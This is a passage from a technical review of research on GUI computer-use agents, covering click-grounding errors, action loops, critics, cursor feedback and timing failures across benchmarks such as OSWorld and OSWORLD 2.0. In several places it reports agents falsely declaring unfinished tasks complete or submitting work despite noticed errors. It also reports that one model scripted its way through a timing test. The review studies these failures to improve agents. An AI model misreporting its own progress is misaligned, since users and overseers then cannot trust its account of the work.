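2. It draws a box around them and expands the box to the smallest window, panel or dialog that contains it.
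3. The memory bank stores this crop with the action and a short description of the subtask.
4. During a new task, the system selects stored runs with similar subtasks and retrieves the five most relevant steps from them.
5. Before each action, a language model checks whether the agent has gone wrong. If so, it blocks the action and retrieves examples of recovery from similar mistakes.

Cropping alone lowered the grounding-error rate from 36.1% to 32.1%, still above the 27.5% without stored screenshots. The complete system lowered it to 22.5% and more than halved misreading. But it adds both the narrower search in step 4 and the error check in step 5, and the results don't show how much each contributed. The check might have helped even without stored examples.

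In one task, an agent had to play an online video in the VLC media player. It opened the right dialog but missed the Play button, then treated the task as finished. Cropped examples did not correct this mistake. With the complete system, the check flagged the error, and the agent pressed Ctrl+N to reopen the dialog and completed the task.

### Action loops and premature completion in small models

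*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) studied models small enough to run on a user's own hardware. It gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and OpenCUA-7B zero, one or four past steps, each with a screenshot and the model's response, and allowed 50 steps per OSWorld task. It then kept the history at four steps and changed the task limit to 15 or 100 steps.

Action loops and premature completion were the main failures in nearly every setting. Qwen was more likely to get stuck in a loop, and OpenCUA to stop too early. With more history or a higher step limit, agents ran out of steps less often but tended to declare unfinished tasks complete instead. In the main experiments, raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps changed average success by 0.1 points for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and lowered it by 1.2 points for OpenCUA-7B.

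The result for history is harder to generalize, because Abaskohi and colleagues found that four extra screenshots raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's success on OSWorld by 8.2 points. Their agent always had the full text of its earlier reasoning. Lee and Choi's agent lost its earlier responses along with the screenshots, though its prompt still listed its previous actions. Perhaps a history full of confident responses makes a task look finished, but neither study tested that.

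Lee and Choi also found that Qwen3-VL-8B repeated its previous action exactly in 32.1% of steps, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B in 29.8% and OpenCUA-7B in 7.1%. Some repeats are legitimate, such as scrolling down a long page. Randomness doesn't explain the difference, because OpenCUA always chose its most probable action while the Qwen models sampled theirs.

### Warnings that the agent ignores

Telling the agent in writing that it is stuck often doesn't change what it does next. When Lee and Choi tried this with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the agent repeated the exact action in 61.5% of cases, and 92.8% of cases ended in failure. When a second check rejected doubtful claims of completion and named the missing evidence, the agent claimed completion again in 73.4% of cases.

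The researchers don't say how often the agent would have repeated itself without a warning, so the 61.5% doesn't show that warnings are useless. The loop warning raised average task success from 35.3% to 37.0%, while the completion check lowered it to 34.2%.

Both checks imitate parts of *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which uses much stronger models. Its completion check lists visible signs of success, and a second judge must confirm them before the agent may stop. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing this check lowered success on OSWorld from 71.67% to 68.81%, a difference of about ten tasks. Removing the loop breaker made no real difference (71.63%), but the loop breaker nearly halved wasted steps for models prone to loops, such as Gemini 3 Flash. Strong models may therefore get stuck less often but still stop too early.

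### Choosing from several candidate actions

Lee and Choi noticed that a stuck model can often produce a better action if it gets several attempts. CANDID uses this in two situations.

When a rule detects a possible loop, the model first confirms that it is stuck. It then proposes four actions, and the software discards any that repeat the failed pattern. If several actions remain, the model chooses one. The model still receives a written warning, but the software filters out repeated actions even if the model ignores it.

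When the agent proposes stopping, CANDID collects four more proposals from the same screen and lets the agent stop only if every valid proposal agrees.

Lee and Choi chose which controls to use for each model before the main tests. The table shows average OSWorld success over five runs.

| Model | Controls | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Loops and completion | 35.3% → 38.8% | 35.4% → 39.7% |
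| Qwen3-VL-8B | Loops | 32.8% → 34.8% | 33.4% → 35.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | Completion | 27.2% → 31.1% | 26.1% → 30.6% |

The gains range from 2.0 to 4.5 points. With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the controls increased total running time by about 10%. Asking for several candidates at every step instead lowered its success rate to 23.5%.

An agent that is stopped from falsely claiming completion may still be unable to finish the task. With a 100-step limit, the completion control reduced OpenCUA-7B's false completions from 241 to 172 per run, but only about 16 more tasks succeeded, while about 45 more ran out of steps. With both controls, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's false completions rose from 97 to 105, probably because some runs escaped a loop and then stopped too early.

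The loop rule may also block the right response to a grounding error. It treats clicks within 80 pixels of each other as the same attempt, so after three tries at a 16-pixel icon, it would discard a corrected click 10 pixels to the side. In a test with Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate was 36.9% when only clicks on exactly the same point counted as repeats, compared with 34.8% under the 80-pixel rule. Lee and Choi caution that such differences may be random, and distances of 40 and 120 pixels gave about the same result as 80. Still, the higher success rate with exact matching is consistent with some of the blocked clicks being useful corrections.

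### Treating a failed action as done

In one of Lee and Choi's examples, OpenCUA-7B had to share a document by email. It attached the document, but its clicks on Send probably missed, and it declared success with the unsent message still open. Three of the four new proposed actions were to click Send, so CANDID rejected the claim of success. When the model had to choose among those three, it explained that the earlier clicks had likely missed. It hadn't identified this grounding error until it had to compare its options.

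*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes similar errors outside pixel-based clicking. In one, a command fails without an error message, and the agent treats it as successful and runs further commands that depend on it. In another, a page loads slowly behind a pop-up. The agent believes it has reached one person's profile but is still on another's, where it carries out its next actions.

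These cases show how errors spread, but not how often. The web agent selected elements by number, not screen position, and the operating-system tasks used only a text terminal. The researchers also built their short example runs around failure patterns from earlier analyses. Their judge assigned "history error accumulation" to 0.1% of failures in the operating-system tasks, about one run, and to none elsewhere. That figure probably understates the problem, because the judge labelled each run by its most immediate cause. A planning mistake that spoiled ten later steps could be counted only as a planning error.

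In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of error directly. They paired recorded phone screens from before an action with a history that listed the action as already carried out. A model that checks the screen should detect that nothing has changed. The table shows how often each model repeated the failed action and how often it chose a correct recovery.

| Model | Repeated the action | Recovered correctly |
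|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 37.0% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 43.3% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Same model, trained on successful steps | 30.4% | 29.7% |
| Same model, trained on successes and failures | 26.5% | 45.5% |
| Same model, after further reinforcement learning | 24.3% | 51.1% |

Avoiding a repeat was much easier than finding the right action. GPT-5.1 rarely repeated itself, but it recovered in only about a fifth of cases. Poor grounding may be part of the reason, since GPT-5.1 also had the lowest grounding score of the models on ordinary steps from the same benchmark.

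Training only on successful steps made recovery less likely. Like Aria-UI, a model trained this way gets no practice in spotting errors in its history. Adding failures to the training data helped considerably. The final model learned to state what each action should change and to check for that change at the next step.

The experiment has no comparison in which the history correctly records that the action failed. It therefore shows that models often respond badly when the history is false, but not how much of the damage the false history causes. It also covers only wrong clicks that change nothing, which are probably the easiest to detect.

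Models can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a text record that is right. *ProBench* (2025) describes agents that click a search box successfully and then keep clicking it. The screen looks almost the same before and after the click, so the agent can't see that it worked. It would do better to trust the record and start typing.

### Four possible mechanisms

An agent's history could lead it to click the wrong place in several ways. The table illustrates four of them with the slide transition example and shows how far researchers have tested each.

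| Possible mechanism | In the slide example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The text records what the agent intended | The history says that slide 2 is selected, but the click missed | Tested with false histories on recorded phone screens |
| The model imitates its own earlier actions | It clicks "Slide Transition" again because it did so before | Tested in text and control tasks, but not for GUI clicks |
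| Irrelevant pixels draw attention away from the target | Old screenshots make it harder to locate Fade | Indirect evidence only |
| The model reuses outdated coordinates | It clicks where Fade was before the panel scrolled | Conjecture |

A long-standing explanation is that agents imitate their earlier actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) showed that policies trained on recordings can learn to repeat the previous action. In driving or walking, an expert's next movement is usually close to the last one, so copying it scores well in training. The paper shows a simulated walker falling because its knee keeps repeating the same movement. GUI recordings should encourage copying less, because people seldom click the same button twice in a row.

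There may be another reason why language models imitate themselves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of wrong answers in a model's history and measured its accuracy at a fixed later turn. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, beyond the effect of a long input, and this happened in larger models too. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), that study's tasks involved looking up values and keeping a running sum, and the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Bang and colleagues' recovery tests also suggest that wrong steps in the history reduce performance in GUI tasks, but they don't show that the agent was copying those steps.

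The evidence that irrelevant parts of old screenshots distract the model is mixed. Cropping the stored screenshots in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* lowered grounding errors by 4.0 points, which suggests distraction, but the drop is only about one standard error. *Spatio-Temporal Token Pruning for Efficient High-Resolution GUI Agents* (2026) measured attention directly and found that it falls sharply as screenshots get older, so old screenshots may waste computation without distracting the model much. Neither paper shows that attention to an irrelevant part of a screenshot changed where the model clicked.

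Many histories contain actions such as "click (512, 742)", and a model could copy those coordinates after the page has moved. An exact repeat could also mean that the model looked at an unchanged screen and calculated the same point again. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) found a related problem in 88 of 335 failures, where the agent's information no longer matched the live screen. One desktop agent, for example, always gave its model a screen size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. But that information came from the agent's tools, not from a record of its earlier clicks.

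A researcher could test for copying by changing only the numbers in the history. If an old click at (512, 742) is changed to (560, 742) and the model's next click on the same screen also shifts to the right, the model is using the old coordinates. If the next click doesn't move, the model is repeating the click because of the screen or the words in the history.

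## Showing the model where its last click landed

A history entry such as "click (512, 742)" gives only coordinates, so the model has to work out what was there. Developers can instead draw the point on the screenshot, so that the model sees its guess next to the element it was aiming for. Some systems do this before executing the click, when a wrong guess wastes only time. Others do it afterwards, when the model can also see how the interface responded but the click may already have done damage.

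### A click four pixels below the File menu

In an invented example, an agent has to export a document as a PDF. It tries to open the File menu, but its click lands four pixels below the word "File", on an empty strip above the toolbar, and nothing happens. The table shows what the model can work out at the next step from three kinds of history, each adding to the one before.

| History | What the model can infer | What it still can't tell |
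|---|---|---|
| The text "clicked File" | It tried to open the menu, and no menu is open now | Whether the menu never opened or opened and closed again |
| The screenshot from before the click, which looks the same as the current one | The click probably had no effect | Whether it missed, the program is slow or the menu is disabled |
| A mark on that earlier screenshot where the click landed | The click fell just below the word, so the next one should be higher | Whether the menu will open once the click lands |

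If the mark were on the word "File", the model could rule out a miss, and waiting or trying a keyboard shortcut would make more sense. Without the mark, the model has the same evidence whether the click hit or missed. Even the second row assumes that the model can tell whether two screenshots differ.

A four-pixel gap is also hard to see. If the developer shrinks a very high-resolution screenshot as much as in Anthropic's checkbox example, the gap becomes about one pixel. A large mark would then cover both the word and the strip below it.

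The mark also has to show where the operating system applied the click. If the developer's code doesn't scale the model's coordinates back up, a mark drawn from those coordinates will appear on "File" while the real click lands somewhere else.

### Moving a cursor before clicking

In *MUG* (2022), an early version of this idea, the user saw which element the agent had selected and could give a further instruction if it was wrong. Allowing several rounds raised task completion by 18 percentage points overall and by 31 on the harder cases. But the user knew the right answer, so each correction could add information about the target, while a mark on the screen shows only where the guess is.

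Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, trained a model called GUI-Cursor to correct itself without a person:

1. The model receives an instruction and a screenshot with a cursor drawn at its centre. It writes down a new position.
2. A program draws the cursor there and returns the new picture.
3. The model compares the cursor with the target. It can also see its earlier pictures and moves. It then moves the cursor again or stops.
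4. The last position becomes the model's answer.

The training used reinforcement learning, with a reward for the final position:

$$r_p = \begin{cases} 1 + \left(1 - d_{\text{centre}}/d_{\max}\right)^2 & \text{inside the target} \\ 1 - d_{\text{edge}} & \text{outside it} \end{cases}$$

Here $d_{\text{centre}}$ is the distance from the target's centre, $d_{\max}$ is the distance from the centre to a corner, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the nearest edge as a fraction of the screen. The model loses 0.2 for each of four faults: stopping outside the target, reaching the target but ending elsewhere, finishing farther from the target than its first guess, and choosing the same position twice.

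On a screenshot 1,920 pixels wide, the position reward is about 0.998 for a guess four pixels to the side of the target and 1 for a hit in the target's corner, so it barely separates the two. If the model stops at the near miss, the penalty lowers its reward to about 0.8. When the researchers removed this penalty, the model almost stopped making corrections, moving the cursor more than once in 0.1% of ScreenSpot-Pro examples, compared with 9.4% under the full reward.

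GUI-Cursor also zooms in on screenshots larger than 1920 by 1080 pixels. It crops an area around the model's first guess, and the model makes any further moves inside that crop. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the version built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.3% with one guess and 56.5% with up to four. But its score without zooming was also 45.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from the closer view rather than from seeing the cursor. The same kind of crop raised the score of GTA1, a grounding model not trained to move a cursor, from 50.1% to 54.0%.

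If the first guess is too far off, zooming crops out the target. This happened in 10.3% of the ScreenSpot-Pro examples, and GUI-Cursor had no way to zoom out again. When asked whether the target was in the crop, the model labeled 31% of the missing targets as missing, but it also mislabeled 20% of the visible ones.

In live tests on OSWorld with o3 as the planner, GUI-Cursor completed 55.2% of tasks within 50 steps, and GTA1 completed 53.1% within 100. Both were built on UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The difference of about eight tasks could be chance, although GUI-Cursor was allowed fewer steps. A version of GUI-Cursor built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 57.1%.

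### Asking for a second guess

General-purpose models can sometimes correct a marked guess without special training. In *Chain-of-Ground*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) drew a coloured shape at the model's first guess and asked it to guess again, keeping the whole screen in view. In *See, Point, Refine*, Mittal, Mittal and colleagues (2026) marked the guess with a red cross and tested a harder skill, placing the text cursor in a code editor. In most of their 257 examples, the model had to place the cursor next to a particular character, such as between the "n" and the "a" in a function's name.

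The table shows accuracy by the number of guesses allowed. The results from Mittal and colleagues are for a prompt that explained how text cursors work.

| Model | Test | One guess | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Cursor (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | ScreenSpot-v2 | 93.2% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| GUI-Cursor (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | ScreenSpot-Pro | 45.3% | 56.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with Chain-of-Ground | ScreenSpot-Pro | 61.4% | 65.8% | 67.5% |
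| Qwen3-VL-235B with Chain-of-Ground | ScreenSpot-Pro | 63.9% | Unclear | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with a red cross | Text cursor | 20.6% | 38.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a red cross | Text cursor | 4.3% | 5.1% | – |

The second guess helped more than the third. Li, Yu and colleagues report 66.7% both for Qwen3-VL-235B alone and for a combination with Qwen3-VL-32B, so the two-guess result for Qwen3-VL-235B is unclear. Their best result, 68.4%, used three different models in sequence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a third guess.

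Drawing the first guess as a mark may matter less than letting the model guess again. With two guesses, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 65.8% when the first was drawn as a mark and 64.3% when the model received only its coordinates as text, a difference of about 24 of the 1,581 targets. The score listed for no feedback, 61.4%, is the same as for a single guess, so a fairer control would ask for a second guess without revealing the first.

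The red-cross experiment has a similar gap, and it also gives the model information that a real agent wouldn't have. The test program checks the first guess against the correct position, prompts for a second only after a miss, and reports the miss to the model. GPT-5.4 corrected 22% of its misses under these conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 started closer to its targets, averaging 32 pixels away compared with 80 for GPT-5.4, but its second guesses reduced that distance by only one pixel.

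Extra guesses take time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Cursor took 0.59 seconds for one guess, 0.71 for two and 0.89 for up to four. The later guesses are faster because they use the crop. Chain-of-Ground sends the whole screen each time, so three guesses require three full passes through a model.

### When a second look spoils a correct guess

A real agent has to decide for itself whether its first guess was right, and it can talk itself out of a good one. If $a_1$ is the accuracy of the first guess, $f$ the share of misses that the second look fixes and $s$ the share of hits that it spoils, the accuracy after the second look is

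$$a_2 = a_1(1 - s) + (1 - a_1)f$$

Accurate grounding models need a very reliable second look. Suppose the second look fixes half of all misses. If the first guess is right 50% of the time, the second look helps as long as it turns fewer than half of the hits into misses. At 95%, that limit drops to about 2.6% of the hits.

Models that haven't been trained to correct a cursor's position can be unreliable at it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.8% on ScreenSpot-v2 when it answered directly, but 36.3% when Zhao and colleagues had it move a cursor for four steps without training. If its first guesses were as accurate as its direct answers, it must have moved the cursor off at least 59% of the targets it had first hit. The unfamiliar task may also have made its first guesses worse. GPT-4o started at only 17.5% and improved to 21.7% over ten steps.

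*LookAgain* (Zhang, Meng et al., 2026) found the same split between newer models. Its program draws a red dot at the model's guess and shows the model a sharp 512-by-512-pixel crop around it. The model then confirms the guess, makes another, or declares that the target isn't on the screen. Without training, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved, while Qwen3-VL-8B got worse because it changed correct guesses.

Chain-of-Ground's results also suggest that a second guess can spoil a correct first one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the second guess lowered accuracy on software development tools from 67.5% to 65.4%, even though the overall score rose. In that category, it must have turned more hits into misses than misses into hits. None of these overall scores measures how often hits are spoiled, because each combines spoiled hits with fixed misses.

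Training can help a model use a second look to correct its clicks. Zhang, Meng and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on examples in which Gemini 3.1 Pro checked and corrected its own guesses. The model learned to imitate Gemini's reasoning about a miss but not the wrong coordinates behind it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model only if it confirmed a correct position or correctly refused an impossible instruction. Its score on OSWorld-G with simplified instructions rose from 67.8% to 81.0%.

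On ScreenSpot-Pro, the trained LookAgain model scored 60.2%, compared with 47.1% for the original model and 55.7% for a version trained with reinforcement learning to make a single guess. Even the 4.5-point gain over the single-guess version doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the mark, because LookAgain also received the sharp crop and learned from Gemini's examples.

### Marking clicks after the interface has responded

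After a click, the model can check where the click landed and what changed. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, describes an agent whose history shows both. When the agent clicks, the program keeps the screenshot from before the click and marks on it where the click landed. If the click in the File example had opened the neighbouring Edit menu instead, the marker would show why. The program draws a drag as a path, a scroll as a direction, and typed text as a small label, and it leaves the latest screenshot unmarked.

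The latest screen should stay unmarked because a mark can hide the next target. GUI-Cursor's drawn cursor is 20 by 31 pixels, large enough to cover a small close button. Zhao and colleagues rely on the model using earlier screenshots to identify what the cursor covers. NorthCUA avoids this by marking only screens where the agent no longer has to click.

NorthCUA drops old screenshots but keeps the text of the actions for longer. When that text grows too long, a model summarises it and leaves out old coordinates, because they may no longer match the screen. Omitting them guards against the conjectured error in which a model copies an outdated position from its history.

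NorthCUA's makers report that its largest version, with 397 billion parameters, has the best results among open-source models on desktop and web tasks. Those results also reflect new training data, written notes and several stages of training, so they don't show that the marks themselves raise task success.

### A critic that checks the proposed click

*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures what a mark contributes. Its system, HiViG, adds a critic model with 8 billion parameters to an existing agent. After each action, the critic compares the screens before and after and updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved. Before the next action, it checks the proposed click.

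For that check, the critic receives the task, the earlier actions and the current screenshot with a red X at the proposed position. It identifies the element under the X, predicts what the click will do, and judges whether that helps with the task. If it rejects the action, it names one of 12 error types and explains the problem, and the agent can then revise the action. The error types include grounding errors, references to screen elements that don't exist, misjudging whether the task is finished, and skipping a preparatory step, such as typing before selecting the search box.

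The researchers had a model alter correct actions from recorded tasks to create bad examples for training the critic. The model chose a plausible error type for each situation, for example moving a click to the empty space beside its target. Another model filtered the results, and in a validation study its decisions agreed with people's in 76.6% of cases. Nobody carried out the altered actions, so the critic learned their expected consequences from descriptions, such as that a click on empty space changes nothing. It may therefore be less prepared for misses with surprising effects.

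A critic can also approve a click because the agent's description sounds right. To prevent this, the description was hidden in 30% of the training examples, so the critic had to check what was under the X.

The table shows task success rates without and with HiViG.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| WebArenaLite-v2 (web) | 13.0% → 25.3% | 30.5% → 45.5% |
| AndroidLab (phone) | 44.2% → 51.5% | 58.0% → 61.6% |
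| WindowsAgentArena (desktop) | 35.7% → 38.0% | 35.8% → 44.2% |

The summary of past progress contributed more than the click check. On the web tasks, the summary alone raised Gemini 3 Flash to 42.9%, while the click check alone raised it to 35.1%. Adding the check to the summary gained another 2.6 points for Gemini and 1.9 for Qwen. The percentages are consistent with a benchmark of 154 tasks, so these gains would be four more tasks for Gemini and three for Qwen.

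The X itself seems to help the critic. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the agent, success on the web tasks was 20.8% when the critic had trained without marks and 25.3% when it had trained with them. On phones, the figures were 46.4% and 51.5%. This is better evidence that drawing the position helps than Chain-of-Ground's comparison with text coordinates, though it comes from a model that judges clicks rather than choosing them.

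Critics can also turn good actions into bad ones. GUI-Critic-R1, an earlier model trained on phone tasks, lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success on the web tasks from 30.5% to 22.1%. Written warnings about action loops had often failed because agents ignored them, but following bad advice can be worse than ignoring it.

HiViG also slows the agent down. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the average step took 8.2 seconds without the critic, 11.5 with the summary, 15.2 with the click check and 17.4 with both.

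### Going back further than the last click

Marking the last click is enough only if the last click was the mistake. Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) observed in *BEAP-Agent* that when an agent recognises an error, an earlier step has often caused it. They don't report how often, but the observation is consistent with Hu and colleagues' median of 17 steps between a mistake and its first recognisable sign.

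BEAP-Agent treats a task as a search through a tree of screens, where each action leads to a new branch. If a branch fails, the agent returns to the nearest earlier screen with an untried action and records the failed route so that it won't take it again. It gets back with ordinary clicks and keystrokes, and a separate component, the Tracker, checks whether it has arrived. The agent needed no training in recovery. GPT-4o acted as the planner and Tracker, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B carried out the actions.

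On OSWorld, BEAP-Agent completed 28.2% of tasks with backtracking and 26.3% without it, a difference of about seven tasks. It tried to backtrack in 35.8% of tasks (about 132), and 65.5% of its attempts returned it to a valid screen, apparently by the Tracker's own judgement. Returning to an earlier screen gives the agent another chance, but it still needs a better idea of what to do there. Removing the Tracker, which also stopped the agent from updating its plan, lowered success to 23.6%.

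Backtracking after the missed click on the File menu would waste time because the click changed nothing. It is more useful when a miss opens the wrong window and the agent works there for several steps before noticing.

### Wrong targets and actions that can't be undone

Marking where the last click landed helps a model notice that it missed its target, but can also make the wrong target seem correct. When an agent in CUA-Recovery opened the computer's local calendar instead of the shared web calendar, a mark would have appeared on the icon it meant to click. GUI-Cursor made a similar mistake when asked to find the button for a timing analysis tool. It chose the wrong button, checked the cursor's position and wrongly confirmed that it had found the target.

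Models sometimes correct their choice of target as well as the cursor's position. In another example, GUI-Cursor had to find "Class Settings", identified that its cursor was on "Class Defaults", and moved left to the right button. Both labels were readable, and the instruction named one of them. An icon whose meaning the model can't interpret provides no such clue. Li, Yu and colleagues show a case in which one model made the same error in all three guesses, while a sequence of three different models found the target.

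A drawn cursor can also confuse a model about what has already happened. In one GUI-Cursor failure, the model placed the cursor on a checkbox for deleting empty audio tracks. It then assumed it had ticked the box and moved on to the "OK" button, although it had not clicked anything. It had started to carry out the task instead of finding a single element.

Some clicks can't be undone. If an agent aims for "Archive" and hits "Delete permanently" beside it, a marked screenshot will show the mistake too late to save the file, so the error has to be caught before the click. HiViG's version of this check adds about seven seconds to a step, so developers could save time by running it only before risky actions. But the program would have to judge the risk from the element under the proposed click, because an agent about to hit "Delete permanently" by accident will still describe its action as "click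 Archive".

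## Tests on screens that change between the look and the click

An agent can choose the right button, aim at its centre and still hit something else if the screen changes before the click arrives. HiViG's critic wouldn't catch this, since it checks the proposed click on the same screenshot the agent used.

### A click that arrives 6.5 seconds late

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between screenshot and click for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Most of it was presumably the time the model took to respond.

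Web pages often change within such a delay. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Forbes homepage, which looks normal at first but then loads an advertisement partly over the spot the agent has chosen, so the click opens the advertiser's page. The table shows the steps of a similar, invented case.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −3.0 s | The agent opens a news page, and the program waits for it to settle |
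| 0 s | The program takes a screenshot, with "Continue reading" at (640, 420) |
| 1.0 s | An advertisement loads and pushes the button down 90 pixels |
| 6.5 s | The click lands at (640, 420), on the advertisement |
| 9.5 s | After another pause, the next screenshot shows the advertiser's site |

The three-second pauses match the test setup in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's paper introducing its harder benchmark. A pause lets the page finish changing before the screenshot, but it doesn't help if an advertisement loads afterwards.

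In this example, the agent correctly located "Continue reading" in the screenshot, but the screen changed before the click, so the location was no longer correct. An offline test would count the click as a hit. If the program marked the click on the earlier screenshot, the mark would appear on "Continue reading", and the model might treat that button as a link to the advertiser.

If the target moves at random, once every $\tau$ seconds on average, the chance that it moves in the $\Delta$ seconds between the look and the click is $1 - e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. With $\tau = 120$ and $\Delta = 6.5$, the chance is about 5% per click, or 66% for at least one move in 20 clicks. Real changes are less evenly spread. Many pages settle soon after they load, so the first click on a new page is probably the riskiest.

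A target that keeps moving is even harder to hit. If a 24-pixel close button drifts at 2 pixels per second, it has moved 13 pixels by the time an average click lands, so a click aimed at its original centre misses.

### The moving pop-up in OSWorld 2.0

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to find a Paris hotel on a travel site and select its Deluxe Suite, but a promotional pop-up gets in the way and keeps moving around the screen. In three consecutive screenshots, the pop-up appears in the upper right, the lower left and the middle right. The agent reads the position of the Close button correctly each time, but the button moves before the click lands.

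*OSWORLD 2.0* describes this as a limit of agents that work from separate screenshots, which more reasoning cannot overcome. Longer reasoning could even make the problem worse by widening the gap between the screenshot and the click. But in one run recorded in the paper's appendix, Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout, though the appendix doesn't explain how.

Only six of the benchmark's 108 tasks involve a continuously changing screen. GPT-5.5 completed three of them and Opus 4.7 two, both higher success rates than on the benchmark as a whole. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.7-Plus and MiniMax M3 completed none. GPT-5.5 completed one of its three, the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, by writing a script that read the game's pixels and generated the inputs. The researchers didn't count this as a test of timing, because the script, rather than the model, monitored the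 screen and responded to it.

Timing is one of five recurring kinds of failure that the researchers identified by reading runs:

- Agents miss information in the instructions, on the screen or in messages that arrive during the task.
- They act on a screen that has since changed.
- They misinterpret specialised material, such as an engineering drawing.
- They don't check their results, or they notice an error and submit the work anyway.
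- They forget details that they gathered early in the task.

The paper gives no count of how often each of the five occurs, but the tasks give agents plenty of opportunity for all of them. The median task takes a skilled person about 48 times as long as the roughly two-minute median in the original OSWorld, and Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 on the original. Every model whose budget the researchers analysed spent less than 7% of it on recovering from and repairing errors.

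Scores have risen quickly since the benchmark appeared in June 2026. The best agent then, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks. Its partial score, which gives credit for the parts of a task an agent gets right, was 54.8%. In early September, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 first, with a partial score of 77.9%. On Steel's OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, Fable 5.1 is listed as completing 41.7% of tasks, but with modified tasks and grading, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable. Neither leaderboard gives separate scores for the six tasks with moving screens.

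### Working out how one screen became the next

After a click goes wrong, an agent has to work out what happened from its screenshots. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested this skill with recordings of people doing 50 office tasks on a Linux desktop.

In the first of two offline tests, the model receives three shuffled screenshots and has to put them in order. In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording, which the model has to identify before ordering the other two. The prompt doesn't reveal whether there is a decoy, so there are 12 possible answers and guessing would succeed 8.3% of the time.

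The table shows the share of sets that each model got completely right, averaged over two reasoning settings. "Dynamic updates" are mostly recordings in which a correction or warning arrives partway through, such as a late cancellation. In "recovery" recordings, the person gets past a problem, such as a failed upload or a notification that covers a button. The arrows show how the share changed when the model also received the task instruction.

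| Model | All sets, no task given | Dynamic updates (88 sets) | Recovery (51 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 47.7% → 44.9% | 77.5% → 68.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.4% | 44.9% → 47.7% | 65.7% → 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.2% | 33.5% → 37.5% | 62.7% → 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6% | 24.4% → 23.3% | 41.2% → 45.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 37.3% | 29.5% → 24.4% | 49.0% → 51.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 31.2% | 28.4% → 21.6% | 34.3% → 37.3% |
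| Kimi K2.6 | 27.5% | 17.6% → 23.3% | 20.6% → 32.4% |
| Holo3.1-35B-A3B | 26.2% | 16.5% → 15.9% | 26.5% → 28.4% |

Without the task instruction, every model did worse on dynamic updates than overall, and all but Kimi K2.6 did better on recovery. Perhaps a problem that appears and then goes away gives clearer clues about the order than a correction that sends the person back to an earlier document. Each category comes from only seven recordings, though, so a few unusual ones could explain the difference.

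Knowing the task helped models spot decoys, raising the average across all models and settings by 6.9 percentage points. But on sets without a decoy, the share they put in the correct order fell by 2.2 points. A model can learn from a task description which documents and programs belong to the job, but not necessarily which of two similar screens came first.

The ordering test is harder than what an agent faces in one respect, because an agent receives its screenshots in order. In the second test, which is closer to real use, the model sees the screen before and after a single action and has to identify the action. The best models had an F1 score of 0.96 for clicks and 0.76 for drags, where 1 is perfect.

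But that test leaves out the cases that matter most here. Reviewers removed pairs where the second screenshot didn't clearly show the action's effect, which can happen when a program responds slowly or a notification appears at the wrong moment. They kept 1,550 of 2,732 pairs.

### Interruptions on a phone

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupted agents during 152 live tasks in popular Android apps. Before each step, a program reads the text on the screen and triggers an interruption if it finds certain keywords, such as at least three of the four tab names in a map app. The interruption might be a low-battery warning, a lost connection, a permission request or an app crash. The agent's response determines what happens next. For example, if the agent refuses a map app access to the phone's location, the app closes.

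| Model | Success without interruptions | Success with interruptions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 23.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 11.2 |
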